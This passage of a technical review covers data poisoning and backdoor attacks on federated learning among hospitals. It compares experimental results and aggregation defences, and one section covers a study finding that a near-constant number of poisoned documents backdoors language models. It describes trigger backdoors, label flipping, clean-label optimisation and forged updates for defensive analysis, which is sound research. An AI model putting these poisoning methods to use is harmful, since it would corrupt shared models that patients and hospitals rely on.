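The experiment mainly tests compromised users, so it is weaker evidence about a compromised organisation. The closest case is a silo whose users are all compromised, but it is one silo in 50. A compromised member would have five times that weight in a federation of ten hospitals, and ten times in a federation of five, such as the OpenFold3 project. Shejwalkar and colleagues credit the result to "very large numbers of benign silos", which a federation that small does not have.

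The closest evidence for a 10% share comes from the same study's simulations of phones, and it is ambiguous. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that data poisoning has a negligible effect even when 10% of phones are compromised, provided the poisoned datasets are of realistic size. But they also write that accuracy losses under plain averaging are "non-trivial" and vary between datasets. With 0.1% of phones compromised and very large poisoned datasets, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on the photographs and from 85.4% to 85.3% on the shopping records.

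Their measure of damage also favours the defender. It compares the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round under attack with the highest it reaches without an attack. A model that climbed to 85% in round 400 and then fell to 60% would be scored at 85%. A federation could end up with the 85% version only if it tested the model after every round on data it trusted and kept the best version.

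More important, the experiment covers only untargeted attacks. An attacker who wants the model to miss one rare tumour would prefer overall accuracy to stay the same. In their appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor even into a system with state-of-the-art defences, although it fails as an untargeted attack on a system with none. So the claim that data poisoning is "completely ineffective" against silos applies only to untargeted attacks.

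The study also leaves out clean-label poisoning. Raj P V and colleagues describe a version in which the attacker changes an image so slightly that its label still looks right, but the network processes it much like an image of another class. They consider such attacks unfeasible when clients' data are heterogeneous, as hospitals' data usually are. If they are right, this omission matters less than the omission of targeted attacks.

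The finding of "no impact" does not hold even for all untargeted attacks, since Bouaziz and colleagues showed that poisoned images could make training collapse. But their attacker adapted the images at every training step, which the attacker that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested could not do.

### False labels for one class

An early, much-cited test of targeted data poisoning shows how much the two measures of damage can differ. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) simulated 50 participants with similar data. The server picked five of them in each of 200 rounds. The malicious participants relabelled all their images of one class as another, such as dogs as cats, and otherwise followed the rules. The main measure was recall, which in this example is the share of dog images that the finished model classifies as dogs.

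Without an attack, the model recognised about 69% of the dogs in the CIFAR-10 photographs. That share was 3 percentage points lower when 4% of participants were malicious, 8 points lower at 10%, 25 points lower at 20% and 50 points lower at 30%. At 40%, the model recognised no dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. These figures are averages over ten runs.

The formula predicts no loss when 10% of the labels are false and all dogs look alike. But real dogs vary, and some resemble cats. False labels most easily change the model's answer for groups of similar photographs that are split almost evenly between dogs and cats. For example, if 55% of a group show dogs and a tenth of those dog labels are changed to "cat", only 49.5% of the group is still labeled "dog", and the model changes its answer for the whole group.

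Tolpegin and colleagues also relabelled aeroplanes as birds. The clean model rarely confused these two classes, yet with 10% of participants malicious, recall for aeroplanes fell by about 10 points, slightly more than for dogs. Raj P V and colleagues describe an attack that picks the two classes whose images are most alike, but these results give little support for that choice.

Uneven participation probably accounts for some of the damage. With five malicious participants among 50, the server picks none of them in about 58% of rounds. When it picks one, that participant has a fifth of the weight, even though only a tenth of all participants are malicious. When 40% of participants are malicious, they form a majority in about 31% of rounds, and the finished model depends heavily on who took part near the end. Silos have the same weight in every round, so training among ten hospitals would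 not have these swings.

Regular participation helps the attacker. Tolpegin and colleagues found that poisoning did the most harm when malicious participants took part often and in the late rounds, as silos do. They also found that the model could recover if the poisoning stopped early.

The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites other work, by Bhagoji and colleagues, in which poisoning with wrong labels was largely ineffective because averaging diluted it with honest updates. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the same group reported that a single attacker who forged its updates could make the model misclassify one chosen image every time. Honest clients outnumbered the attacker in both cases, but only an attacker who forged updates could compensate by sending a stronger one.

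### Ten clients in every round

A recent experiment comes much closer to the layout of a real cross-silo federation. In *Federated Art Chase*, a report written for a summer school, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained a model across ten clients, all of which took part in each of 50 rounds. The task was to recognise simple sketches, such as circles, stars and clouds, that people had drawn in an online game. The clients held different mixes of sketches, and the server weighted each client by its number of records.

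Perifanis and Pavlidis trained the model centrally on 40,000 sketches until it was 97.5% accurate, then let the clients adjust only its last layer. Training only that layer is the same as logistic regression with ten classes, so the formula for competing labels ought to apply.

The compromised clients relabelled all their circles as doughnuts. The table shows how many of 500 circles the final model misclassified as doughnuts.

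| Compromised clients | Their share of the total weight | Share of all circles relabelled | Circles mistaken for doughnuts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% |

Five compromised clients with half the total weight did no damage, while three with a third of the weight did some. The three happened to hold most of the circles, the attacked class. Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that the damage depends on the share of the attacked class that is falsely labelled, not on the share of clients that are malicious. In medicine, this makes specialist hospitals the main concern. If one of ten members treats two thirds of all patients with a rare tumour, it alone controls most of the labels for that tumour.

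The formula correctly predicts the direction of the effect but overstates the damage. With 64.3% of circle labels false, $p$ should settle at 0.36 and the model should misclassify nearly every circle, but it misclassified only one in eight. One reason is that the model started out almost certain about circles and was still changing slowly when the experiment stopped. Perifanis and Pavlidis also gave the clients the sketches that were hardest for the starting model, then tested the resulting model on ordinary sketches. False labels on odd-looking circles may have little effect on how the model classifies ordinary ones, especially since 403 of the 500 test circles were in its initial training data.

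A hospital federation that starts with a good pretrained model may have similar protection, but could lose it if it keeps training for hundreds of rounds. Each row of the table comes from a single run with its own choice of compromised clients, so small differences between rows mean nothing.

### Backdoors

A backdoor attacker has an advantage over a label flipper because no honest client has records with the trigger. When a label flipper mislabels circles, the false labels compete with the true labels on honest clients' circles. If a backdoor attacker instead puts a small mark in the corner of some images and labels them all "doughnut", every image with that mark has the attacker's label, so $h$ in the formula is zero.

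Perifanis and Pavlidis tested this in the same federation. Each compromised client added a white mark of 32 pixels to a fifth of its sketches and relabelled them as doughnuts. They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of other sketches that the model classifies as doughnuts when they carry the mark. It was 0.4% without an attack, 0.7% with one compromised client, 21.9% with three, 31.3% with five and 54.7% with all ten. At the end of training, overall accuracy was at most 0.8 points lower than without an attack, although with all ten clients compromised it had dipped by 1.8 points earlier in training.

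One compromised client in ten had almost no success, even though no other client contradicted its labels. Perifanis and Pavlidis point out that their design makes backdoors difficult. Clients cannot change the earlier layers, so the attack works only if those layers already respond to the mark. The success rate was also still rising when training ended.

In *BackFed*, a benchmark for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let the clients train the whole network. Their test on the CIFAR-10 photographs had 100 clients, ten of them compromised, and the server picked ten clients at random in each round. After the model had trained for 2,000 rounds without interference, the attackers spent 300 rounds poisoning 20 of every 64 images they trained on. Dao and colleagues averaged the attacks' success rate over the last 30 of those 300 rounds, then tracked the model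 for another 300 to see how long the backdoor lasted.

With a fixed mark and plain averaging, the attack succeeded 58% of the time. The backdoor kept working on more than half of the marked images for 263 rounds after the attack stopped. On handwritten characters, with 3,550 clients and 30 per round, the success rate was 65%, but the backdoor faded after 48 rounds.

The ten attackers in the photograph test poisoned about 3% of all the data, only slightly more than the 2% poisoned by the single compromised client in the sketch experiment. Yet the result was 58% in the photograph test and 0.7% in the sketch experiment. Training the whole network in the photograph test probably explains much of the difference, since the network can then learn to detect the mark. The attack in that test also lasted six times as long. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure of the cause.

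Attacks called A3FL and IBA did even better, succeeding 97% and 100% of the time on the photographs. In these attacks, the attacker uses the current model to help design a trigger that already resembles features of the target class. However, Dao and colleagues observed that triggers of this type fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning had begun, so only the increase above that initial rate is due to poisoning.

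The benchmark overstates what an attacker who could only alter data could do. Its attackers control the whole training procedure on their clients, and the optimised triggers depend on seeing each new model and coordinating between clients. The fixed mark needs none of this, because someone who marked and relabelled 31% of a hospital's archive would produce much the same training data.

The benchmark understates the danger to silos from the distributed attack described in the previous section, in which the attackers divide the trigger among themselves. The attack's success rate was only 38% on the photographs and 0.2% on the characters. Dao and colleagues attribute these low rates to the random selection of clients, because the attackers rarely took part at the same time. Silos always take part together, and when the attackers were made to do so, as the attack's inventors had assumed, the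 attack became more successful and lasted longer.

Dao and colleagues also found mistakes in the published code of several attacks. A3FL's code allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack became significantly weaker once they corrected this. Neurotoxin's code trained and tested the backdoor on the same data. Success rates from papers whose code nobody has checked may therefore be too high.

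### The results side by side

All the results in this table are for plain or weighted averaging, without any defence.

| Experiment | Clients (per round) | What the attacker corrupts | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 50 (50) | all data from a percentage of the silos' users | lower overall accuracy | negligible loss |
| Tolpegin and colleagues | 50 (5) | every dog label at 10% of clients | dogs taken for cats | 8 points fewer dogs recognised |
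| Perifanis and Pavlidis | 10 (10) | every circle label at 1 client | circles taken for doughnuts | no effect |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis | 10 (10) | every circle label at 3 clients with most of the circles | circles taken for doughnuts | 12.6% of circles misread |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis | 10 (10) | a fifth of the sketches at 1 client | backdoor | 0.7% success |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis | 10 (10) | a fifth of the sketches at 3 clients | backdoor | 21.9% success |
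| Dao and colleagues, photographs | 100 (10) | 31% of the images at 10% of clients | backdoor with a fixed mark | 58% success |

The case that matters most to a small federation, one compromised silo in ten, was tested only in the two sketch experiments with a single bad client. The attack failed both times, which is mildly reassuring, but the client held only 31 of the 1,381 circles and could hardly have outweighed the other clients' labels for them. None of these experiments gave a single silo 50 false records against five honest ones, the attack suggested by the arithmetic.

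The datasets also differ greatly from those held by hospitals and banks. Shejwalkar and colleagues used public images and shopping records because the data in real federations are proprietary. Radiologists disagree about faint tumours more often than people disagree about what a circle is, so more scans lie near an even split, where a few false labels can change the outcome. Real federations may be easier to poison than these experiments suggest, but showing this would require an experiment on medical labels.

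### Forged updates for comparison

Forged updates do much more damage than poisoned data in comparable tests. Dao and colleagues also tried an attack in which the compromised clients join only one round and enlarge their updates enough to replace the global model. With the same fixed mark on the same photographs, one round of this attack succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 58% for 300 rounds of ordinary poisoning. XFED's forged updates, described earlier, also removed most of a model's accuracy under plain averaging.

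Methods for disguising malicious updates have continued to improve. The method in *Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the harmful changes in a small part of the network and makes the rest of the update look honest. Applied to four existing attacks, it more than doubled the model's error rate on average compared with the original attacks, and in some cases raised it sevenfold. The tests included cross-silo federations and eight defences.

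### A constant number of poisoned documents

Research on large language models has cast doubt on measuring poison as a percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a study involving Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Planting a backdoor took nearly the same number of poisoned documents throughout, although the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning.

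This fits the idea that honest and poisoned labels compete, since adding honest documents adds no competition if none of them contain the trigger. It also fits how models train. A poisoned document affects the model when it appears in a batch, and its share of that batch depends on the batch size, not the dataset size.

If the finding carried over to federated learning, ten hospitals fine-tuning a language model on their patients' notes could not protect themselves by recruiting more members or collecting more notes. A contractor who slipped a fixed number of poisoned notes into one hospital's archive would succeed however many clean notes the federation had.

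Souly and colleagues did not test federated training, and their result might not hold there because the server multiplies each client's whole update by the client's weight. Suppose ten hospitals have 1,000 notes each, and some of one hospital's notes are poisoned. If weights are proportional to the number of notes, that hospital's weight is 0.1. If the other nine grow to 100,000 notes each, its weight falls to about 0.001, and its poisoned notes then have about a hundredth of their earlier effect on the shared model in each round. Equal weights would prevent this dilution, and a constant number of poisoned notes might well be enough for a federation with a given number of clients.

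Researchers could run a simple test by keeping the number of poisoned notes at one client fixed, adding honest data at the others, and measuring whether the backdoor weakens. They would do this once with clients weighted by their number of records and once with equal weights. The sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis used federated fine-tuning, but it cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned sketches from the effect of their percentage, because the total amount of data stayed the same and both rose together.

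## How the assumed attacker changes the choice of aggregation rule

Hospitals that fear poisoned data may want to replace the plain average with a robust aggregation rule such as Krum or the trimmed mean. Researchers designed most of these rules against Byzantine clients, which may send any update. A hospital with false labels sends much milder updates. The drawback of guarding against the stronger attacker is that the server discards or discounts unusual updates, including some from honest hospitals with unusual patients.

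### What robust rules cost when hospitals differ

Suppose nine general hospitals and one children's hospital train a shared model, and one of its parameters helps it recognise a tumour that only children get. The general hospitals have no scans of this tumour and send a change of 0 for the parameter, while the children's hospital sends 5. The plain average is 0.5, so the model gradually learns to recognise the tumour. The median and the trimmed mean with $m = 1$ are both 0, so they discard the only change that would help the model recognise it. Krum would probably discard that change too, by selecting a general hospital's update.

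Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the accuracy of many aggregation rules on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients whose data differed. The plain average, the trimmed mean and norm bounding all reached 86.6%. Multi-Krum reached 86.2% and the median 84.2%, but Krum, which keeps a single client's update, reached only 46.9%. With 1,000 clients, the server can drop a few and still have others with similar data, but in a federation of ten hospitals, dropping one may remove the only source of its kind of data.

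Trimming can then fail completely, for example in softmax regression, which is logistic regression for more than two classes, with a separate set of parameters for each class. Suppose ten clients each hold images of a different handwritten digit. An untrained model gives every digit a probability of 0.1. For the parameters that recognise a 3, the client with the 3s sends a change proportional to +0.9 times the brightness of each pixel in its average image. Every other client sends −0.1 times the brightness in its own average image. With $m = 1$, the server drops the largest value for each pixel, which is the only one that can be positive. The remaining values are zero or negative, so the first step cannot raise the model's score for a 3 on any image. The same is true for the other nine digits.

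### When the plain average is more robust

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, proved that the plain average can withstand false labels better than robust rules do. Their attacker may change any share of the labels at some clients, but not the inputs or the training procedure. Let $g_k$ be the gradient that client $k$ computes from its records, and $\bar g$ the average gradient of the honest clients. The result depends on four quantities:

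- $\delta$ is the share of clients with poisoned labels, or 0.1 for one hospital in ten.
- $\xi$ is the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and $\bar g$, whatever the current model. It measures how much the honest clients differ.
- $A$ is the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and $\bar g$. It measures how far false labels can pull.
- $\rho$ describes the robust rule. Whatever the poisoned clients send, the rule's result is no further from the honest average than $\rho$ times the distance of the most unusual honest message.

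If all clients have equal weight and $\tilde g$ is the average gradient of the poisoned ones, the plain average is

$$(1-\delta)\,\bar g + \delta\,\tilde g = \bar g + \delta\,(\tilde g - \bar g),$$

so its error is at most $\delta A$. The error of a robust rule is at most about $\rho\,\xi$. These errors keep training from reaching a point where $\bar g$ is zero. After many rounds, the average of $\lVert \bar g \rVert^2$ is at most of the order of

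$$\delta^2 A^2 \ \text{ for the plain average}, \qquad \rho^2 \xi^2 \ \text{ for a robust rule},$$

with the same constant in front of both. Peng and colleagues also assume that the prediction error cannot fall without limit, that its gradient changes smoothly, and that gradients from single records vary only so much within a client. An earlier version of their proof ignored this variation. In the later one, clients send a running average of their gradients in every round. The theorem does not cover hospitals that take 100 training steps between averages.

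No rule can have a $\rho$ smaller than $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when fewer than a third of the clients are poisoned. With one poisoned hospital in ten, this minimum is 0.125, or 1.25 times $\delta$. The plain average therefore has a better guarantee than any robust rule can have whenever $A$ is less than 1.25 times $\xi$. With three poisoned hospitals in ten, the factor rises to 2.5. For the trimmed mean, Peng and colleagues proved only $\rho = 1.125$ with one poisoned client in ten, which makes the factor about 11. These comparisons are between worst cases, and a robust rule may do much better than its guarantee.

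False labels keep $A$ small because they barely affect the length of a gradient. In logistic regression, no label can make a record's gradient longer than its input. Softmax regression has a similar limit, and both limits apply to honest and poisoned clients alike. If every honest client holds a class that no other honest client has, $\xi$ is of the same order as the limit, so $A$ cannot be much larger than $\xi$. Peng and colleagues proved that in this case no rule that treats clients anonymously can improve on the order of $\delta^2\xi^2$, which the plain average achieves. When honest hospitals already disagree about as much as a poisoned one could disagree with them, the server has little to detect, and trying to exclude the poisoned hospital discards much of the honest hospitals' work.

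The bounds also show which robust rules can become much less accurate as the number of poisoned clients grows. Under FABA, the server repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average. FABA's error bound has a factor of $\delta^2/(1-3\delta)^2$, which is 0.02 when one client in ten is poisoned and 9 when three in ten are. The plain average's factor, $\delta^2$, rises only from 0.01 to 0.09 over the same range.

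### Experiments with ten clients

Peng and colleagues tested the theory with ten clients, one of them poisoned, as in a small federation. In one set of experiments, the clients trained a small neural network on the MNIST digits, and the poisoned client changed each label $b$ to $9-b$ with a given probability. The researchers divided the digits among the clients using a parameter $\beta$, with smaller values making the clients' data more different. At $\beta = 5$, the choice of rule hardly mattered, as every rule reached between 93.7% and 94.6% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, for two more uneven divisions. In LFighter, a defence designed for flipped labels, the server groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser group.

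| $\beta$ | Labels flipped at the poisoned client | Plain average | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 91.3 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 93.7 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 93.8 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 80.5 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 80.1 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 93.6 | 77.1 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

With the most uneven data, the trimmed mean was less accurate without any attack than the plain average was when one client flipped every label. Adopting it would therefore reduce a federation's accuracy more than the attack would. But at $\beta = 0.1$ with all labels flipped, FABA and LFighter beat the plain average by about 11 points.

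The full results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Across six values of $\beta$ and five attack strengths, the plain average was the most accurate in 15 of the 30 combinations, sometimes by margins too small to matter. When the poisoned client flipped all its labels, the plain average was the most accurate only with the most uneven data. At $\beta = 0.1$, FABA did better against a client that flipped all its labels than against one that flipped 60%, probably because a thoroughly poisoned client is easier to tell from an honest one. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can choose the share of labels to flip accordingly.

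Peng and colleagues also gave each client a single class and trained other models, including an image network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The plain average did best in all of these tests, and it generally still did best when they poisoned two or three clients. Its accuracy was still lower than without an attack, which was unavoidable because a poisoned client held the only images of its class and no honest client could correct the labels.

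Most hospitals have scans both with and without tumours, so their data are unlikely to differ as much as those of clients that each hold a single digit. The intermediate case in the table may be a better guide, and there the best rule depends on how many labels the attacker flips. To compare the rules on their own data, the members can train once with each, then repeat the training while each hospital in turn flips some labels in a copy of its archive. If the robust rule is nearly as accurate as the plain average without an attack, it is worth using as a precaution.

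Robust rules have a further disadvantage in federations without a server, where each hospital averages only with its neighbours in a network. If one of a hospital's three neighbours is poisoned, a quarter of the contributions it averages, counting its own, are poisoned, even if only one hospital in ten is poisoned overall. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that the error of robust rules depends on who is linked to whom, while the error of a suitably weighted average does not. In the paper's opening example, with ten members holding one digit each, changing only the pattern of links made robust rules fall behind the weighted average.

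### The case for robust rules

The advantage of plain averaging depends on $A$ being bounded. Peng and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that this bound does not hold for data poisoning in general, because an attacker who can also change the inputs may produce gradients of any size. Checking pixel values removes the crudest of these inputs but is not enough to protect deep networks, since Bouaziz and colleagues made training collapse under plain averaging using images with only valid pixel values.

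Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in 2024 that a version of the trimmed mean is optimal against poisoned data, up to constant factors. Their result appears to contradict that of Peng and colleagues because the two papers assume different attackers. Farhadkhani and colleagues allow the attacker to replace a hospital's dataset with anything, as a hospital's management could do by fabricating scans. Peng and colleagues allow the attacker to change only the labels, as a dishonest labelling contractor could.

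Farhadkhani and colleagues also found a slowdown that no rule can avoid. When $f$ of $n$ hospitals are poisoned, the number of rounds needed to average out the randomness of training grows in proportion to $(1+f)/n$. One poisoned hospital in ten therefore doubles that part of the training time, and three quadruple it, up to constant factors. Tolerating poisoned hospitals slows training in this way even if the honest hospitals' data are all alike.

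The conclusion that protection against forged updates is not excessive concerns how well the model fits the honest hospitals' records. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) instead studied how well the model works on new patients. They measured stability, which is how much the model's error can change when one honest record changes. A stable method does about as well on new patients as on its training records.

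A robust rule can be unstable because changing one record may change which clients' gradients the server uses. Boudou and colleagues illustrate this with three clients and a rule that averages the two most similar gradients. If the gradients are 0, −1 and 0.99, the server averages 0 and 0.99 and gets about 0.5. If one of the first client's 50 records changes so that the client's gradient becomes −0.02, that gradient is closer to −1 than to 0.99, so the server averages −0.02 and −1 and gets −0.51. The plain average of all three would have moved only from −0.003 to −0.01.

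Boudou and colleagues proved that, with $f$ bad clients out of $n$ and a robust rule of this kind, poisoned data add instability in proportion to $f/(n-f)$. When a third or more of the clients are bad, forged updates add at least an amount proportional to $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$. With four bad hospitals in ten, the first expression is 0.67 and the second is 1.41. Forged updates do more harm because the attacker can watch the training and react, whereas the data poisoner in their analysis must fix its dataset beforehand. The proof of this gap does not cover one or three bad hospitals in ten, but in a simulation with 15 clients, forged updates did more harm at every number of bad clients from one to seven.

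These results give the members a reason to prevent forgery rather than merely tolerate it, but they do not make the plain average safe. Boudou and colleagues stress that it has no guarantee of working when clients misbehave arbitrarily. A single hospital can control the result by multiplying its update by a huge number. A federation that chooses the plain average because it expects only false labels is therefore relying on nobody ever altering the software.

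### Limits on weight and length

Two simple limits reduce this risk without discarding anyone. The first caps each silo's weight. The theorem for the plain average assumes that all clients hold equally many records. Otherwise, $\delta$ is in effect the poisoned hospital's share of the weight. If that hospital enters 9,000 records while nine others hold 1,000 each, it has half the weight instead of a tenth, and the $\delta^2$ in the error bound grows 25-fold. If the server counts at most 2,000 records per hospital, the poisoned hospital's weight falls to 2,000/11,000, or 18%.

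The cap must also apply to the records a hospital trains on in each round, because a larger dataset means more training steps and usually a larger update. The cap penalises an honest hospital that really has 9,000 scans. It also doesn't protect against false labels for a rare tumour, since 50 of them fit easily within any reasonable cap, and a specialist hospital can hold most of the federation's cases of that tumour without being large.

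Norm bounding limits the length of each update. If honest updates have length 1 and the threshold is 1.5, one forger among ten clients can move the average by at most 0.15 per round, however large an update it sends. In effect, the threshold caps $A$ for forgers, which the plain average does not. An unusual honest hospital still influences the average, although the server shortens its update if it exceeds the threshold. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured no loss of accuracy from norm bounding but list its theoretical robustness as "not established".

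Poisoned data usually pass this test, because false labels change an update's direction more than its length. An attacker who forges updates can also push the model by 0.15 in the same direction every round. Training then settles where the honest hospitals' average update has a length of about 0.17, because nine tenths of that is about 0.15, which cancels the push. The resulting model is somewhat wrong, but it does not collapse.

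### Checks on records and on the finished model

Each hospital can look for false labels before training, for example by having a second radiologist read a sample that includes every scan of each rare tumour. Farhadkhani and colleagues analysed a further defence for use during training, in which each hospital applies a robust rule to the gradients of its own records and the server applies another to the hospitals' updates. The remaining error is of the order of the sum of the two terms given earlier, one for wholly corrupt hospitals and one for bad records scattered among the others. No method can improve on that order in general. The defence suits a case where a contractor mislabels 2% of the scans at all ten hospitals, because the server then has no clean majority. But rare tumours are unusual among a hospital's own scans too, so the hospital may discount the records it most needs. A hospital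 with dishonest management can also skip the checks.

The other members all receive the global model and can test it on records they have kept out of training, but a single member may have too few relevant records to detect poisoning. Suppose each of nine honest hospitals has eight test scans of a rare tumour, and poisoning doubles the share of missed tumours from 10% to 20%. Each hospital would expect 1.6 misses instead of 0.8, a difference it could not distinguish from chance. The nine can add up their counts without sharing anything else, and would then expect about 14 misses instead of seven among 72 scans, which is hard to attribute to chance.

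Such tests seldom reveal a backdoor, because honest test scans do not carry the trigger. Peng and colleagues mention a defence that removes network units that stay inactive on clean data, since these may contain a backdoor. If every member holds the same test set, the attacker has it too and can make sure that the model passes. Each hospital should therefore keep some test records to itself.

A bad test result also does not show which hospital sent the poisoned update. The server could build ten versions of the new model, each leaving out one hospital's update, and ask the members to test them all. The version without the poisoned update should do better. But the version without the children's hospital's update might also do better at the nine general hospitals, so a majority vote could expel that honest hospital.

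To settle such cases, the members can agree by contract to let an outside auditor enter any hospital and check its labels. Registering a fingerprint of each dataset before training would keep a hospital from showing the auditor a cleaner one. Random audits also deter fraud. If the auditor visited three of the ten hospitals at random and always detected fraud there, a dishonest management that stood to lose 50 million euros if caught would face an expected loss of 15 million.

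Clean-label poisoning can slip past nearly all of these measures. The attacker wants the model to miss the tumour in a particular scan $t$. It takes a healthy scan $b$ and searches for an image

$$x = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(t) \rVert^2 + \eta\,\lVert x - b \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\phi$ is the network's internal response to an image and $\eta$ sets how closely $x$ must resemble $b$. Training on $x$ with its correct label, "no tumour", teaches the network to call $t$ healthy. The weight and length of the update can be normal, a second reader agrees with the label, and no member's test set is likely to contain $t$. Raj P V and colleagues doubt that such attacks work when clients' data are heterogeneous, but a federation of similar hospitals cannot rely on that. An auditor could compare the training images with the originals in the scanner's archive, which would expose the alteration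 unless the attacker had changed the originals as well.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

Many of these defences require the server to see each hospital's update, and a hospital may object, because an update can reveal something about the patients behind it. Secure aggregation removes the objection by hiding single updates. Suppose three hospitals want to send 2, 3 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one partner adds and the other subtracts. If hospitals A and B choose 50, B and C choose 20, and A and C choose 70, they send

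$$2 + 50 + 70 = 122, \qquad 3 - 50 + 20 = -27, \qquad 4 - 20 - 70 = -86 .$$

The total is 9, as it should be, because the random numbers cancel out. Each single number is meaningless to the server.

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the hospitals' updates to the server. That is enough to compute the plain average, but the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, FABA and LFighter all need each hospital's update. The server also cannot measure the length of a single update or check how similar two hospitals' updates are. It cannot repeat a round without one hospital to get this information, because subtracting the new sum from the old would reveal that hospital's update, which the protocol is meant to prevent.

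The hospitals can instead weaken the protection by masking their updates only in pairs, which gives the server five totals to compare. One bad hospital then spoils one total in five, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values discards the contributions of four hospitals instead of two. Three colluders in different pairs spoil three of the five totals, so the honest totals are no longer a majority.

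The server can still enforce norm bounding on hidden updates if each hospital attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the norm of its update does not exceed the threshold. Boudou and colleagues also recommend proofs that the inputs lie in a permitted range and that the update was computed from a dataset fixed in advance, but they add that such proofs do not guard against poisoned data. Attested training software could also clip the update to the threshold before masking it. Tests of the global model and audits inside the hospitals remain possible under secure aggregation because neither requires the server to see individual updates.

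### Ten hospitals and three assumptions

The sensible choice for ten hospitals depends on what they think a bad member can do.

| Assumption | Aggregation rule | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Bad records only, with the software secure | plain average with capped weights, or a robust rule if a rehearsal favours it | compatible with the plain average |
| One dishonest hospital that may forge its update | average with norm bounding, or a trimmed mean with $m = 1$ if the hospitals are similar | only with proof of each update's length |
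| Three hospitals that collude and may forge | norm bounding as a stopgap, since no rule is dependable when hospitals differ | only with proof of each update's length |

If the hospitals expect only bad records, they should spend most of their effort on label quality. An aggregation rule cannot correct for bad labels in a rare class when one member supplies most of its cases. If a rehearsal shows that FABA or LFighter loses little accuracy on honest data, the members have to decide whether its protection from thorough label flipping is worth the privacy they give up.

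The members can't use an unprotected plain average if even one hospital might forge its update. Norm bounding is the safer default when the hospitals have different patients, because it keeps all ten in the average. The trimmed mean can limit a forger more tightly when the hospitals are similar. The members still have to do the work on labels under either rule, because a hospital that can forge its update can also poison its records and send an update of ordinary length.

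Three colluding forgers among ten hospitals weaken every rule. The trimmed mean must drop three values at each end, which leaves only four of ten. Multi-Krum must leave more than $2m + 2 = 8$ updates unselected, so it can select only one. This makes it identical to Krum, which fell to 46.9% on heterogeneous photographs. With norm bounding at 1.5, the colluders can push the average by 0.45 per round. The seven honest hospitals outweigh them only if their own average update is longer than about 0.64, which is unlikely when their data differ, because their updates then partly cancel out.

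If three colluding hospitals can change only their labels, the plain average may still be the best aggregation rule for a federation whose hospitals have very different data, as it generally was in Peng and colleagues' tests with three poisoned clients. Attested software, which limits colluders to changing their own records, could therefore help such a federation more than a better aggregation rule.
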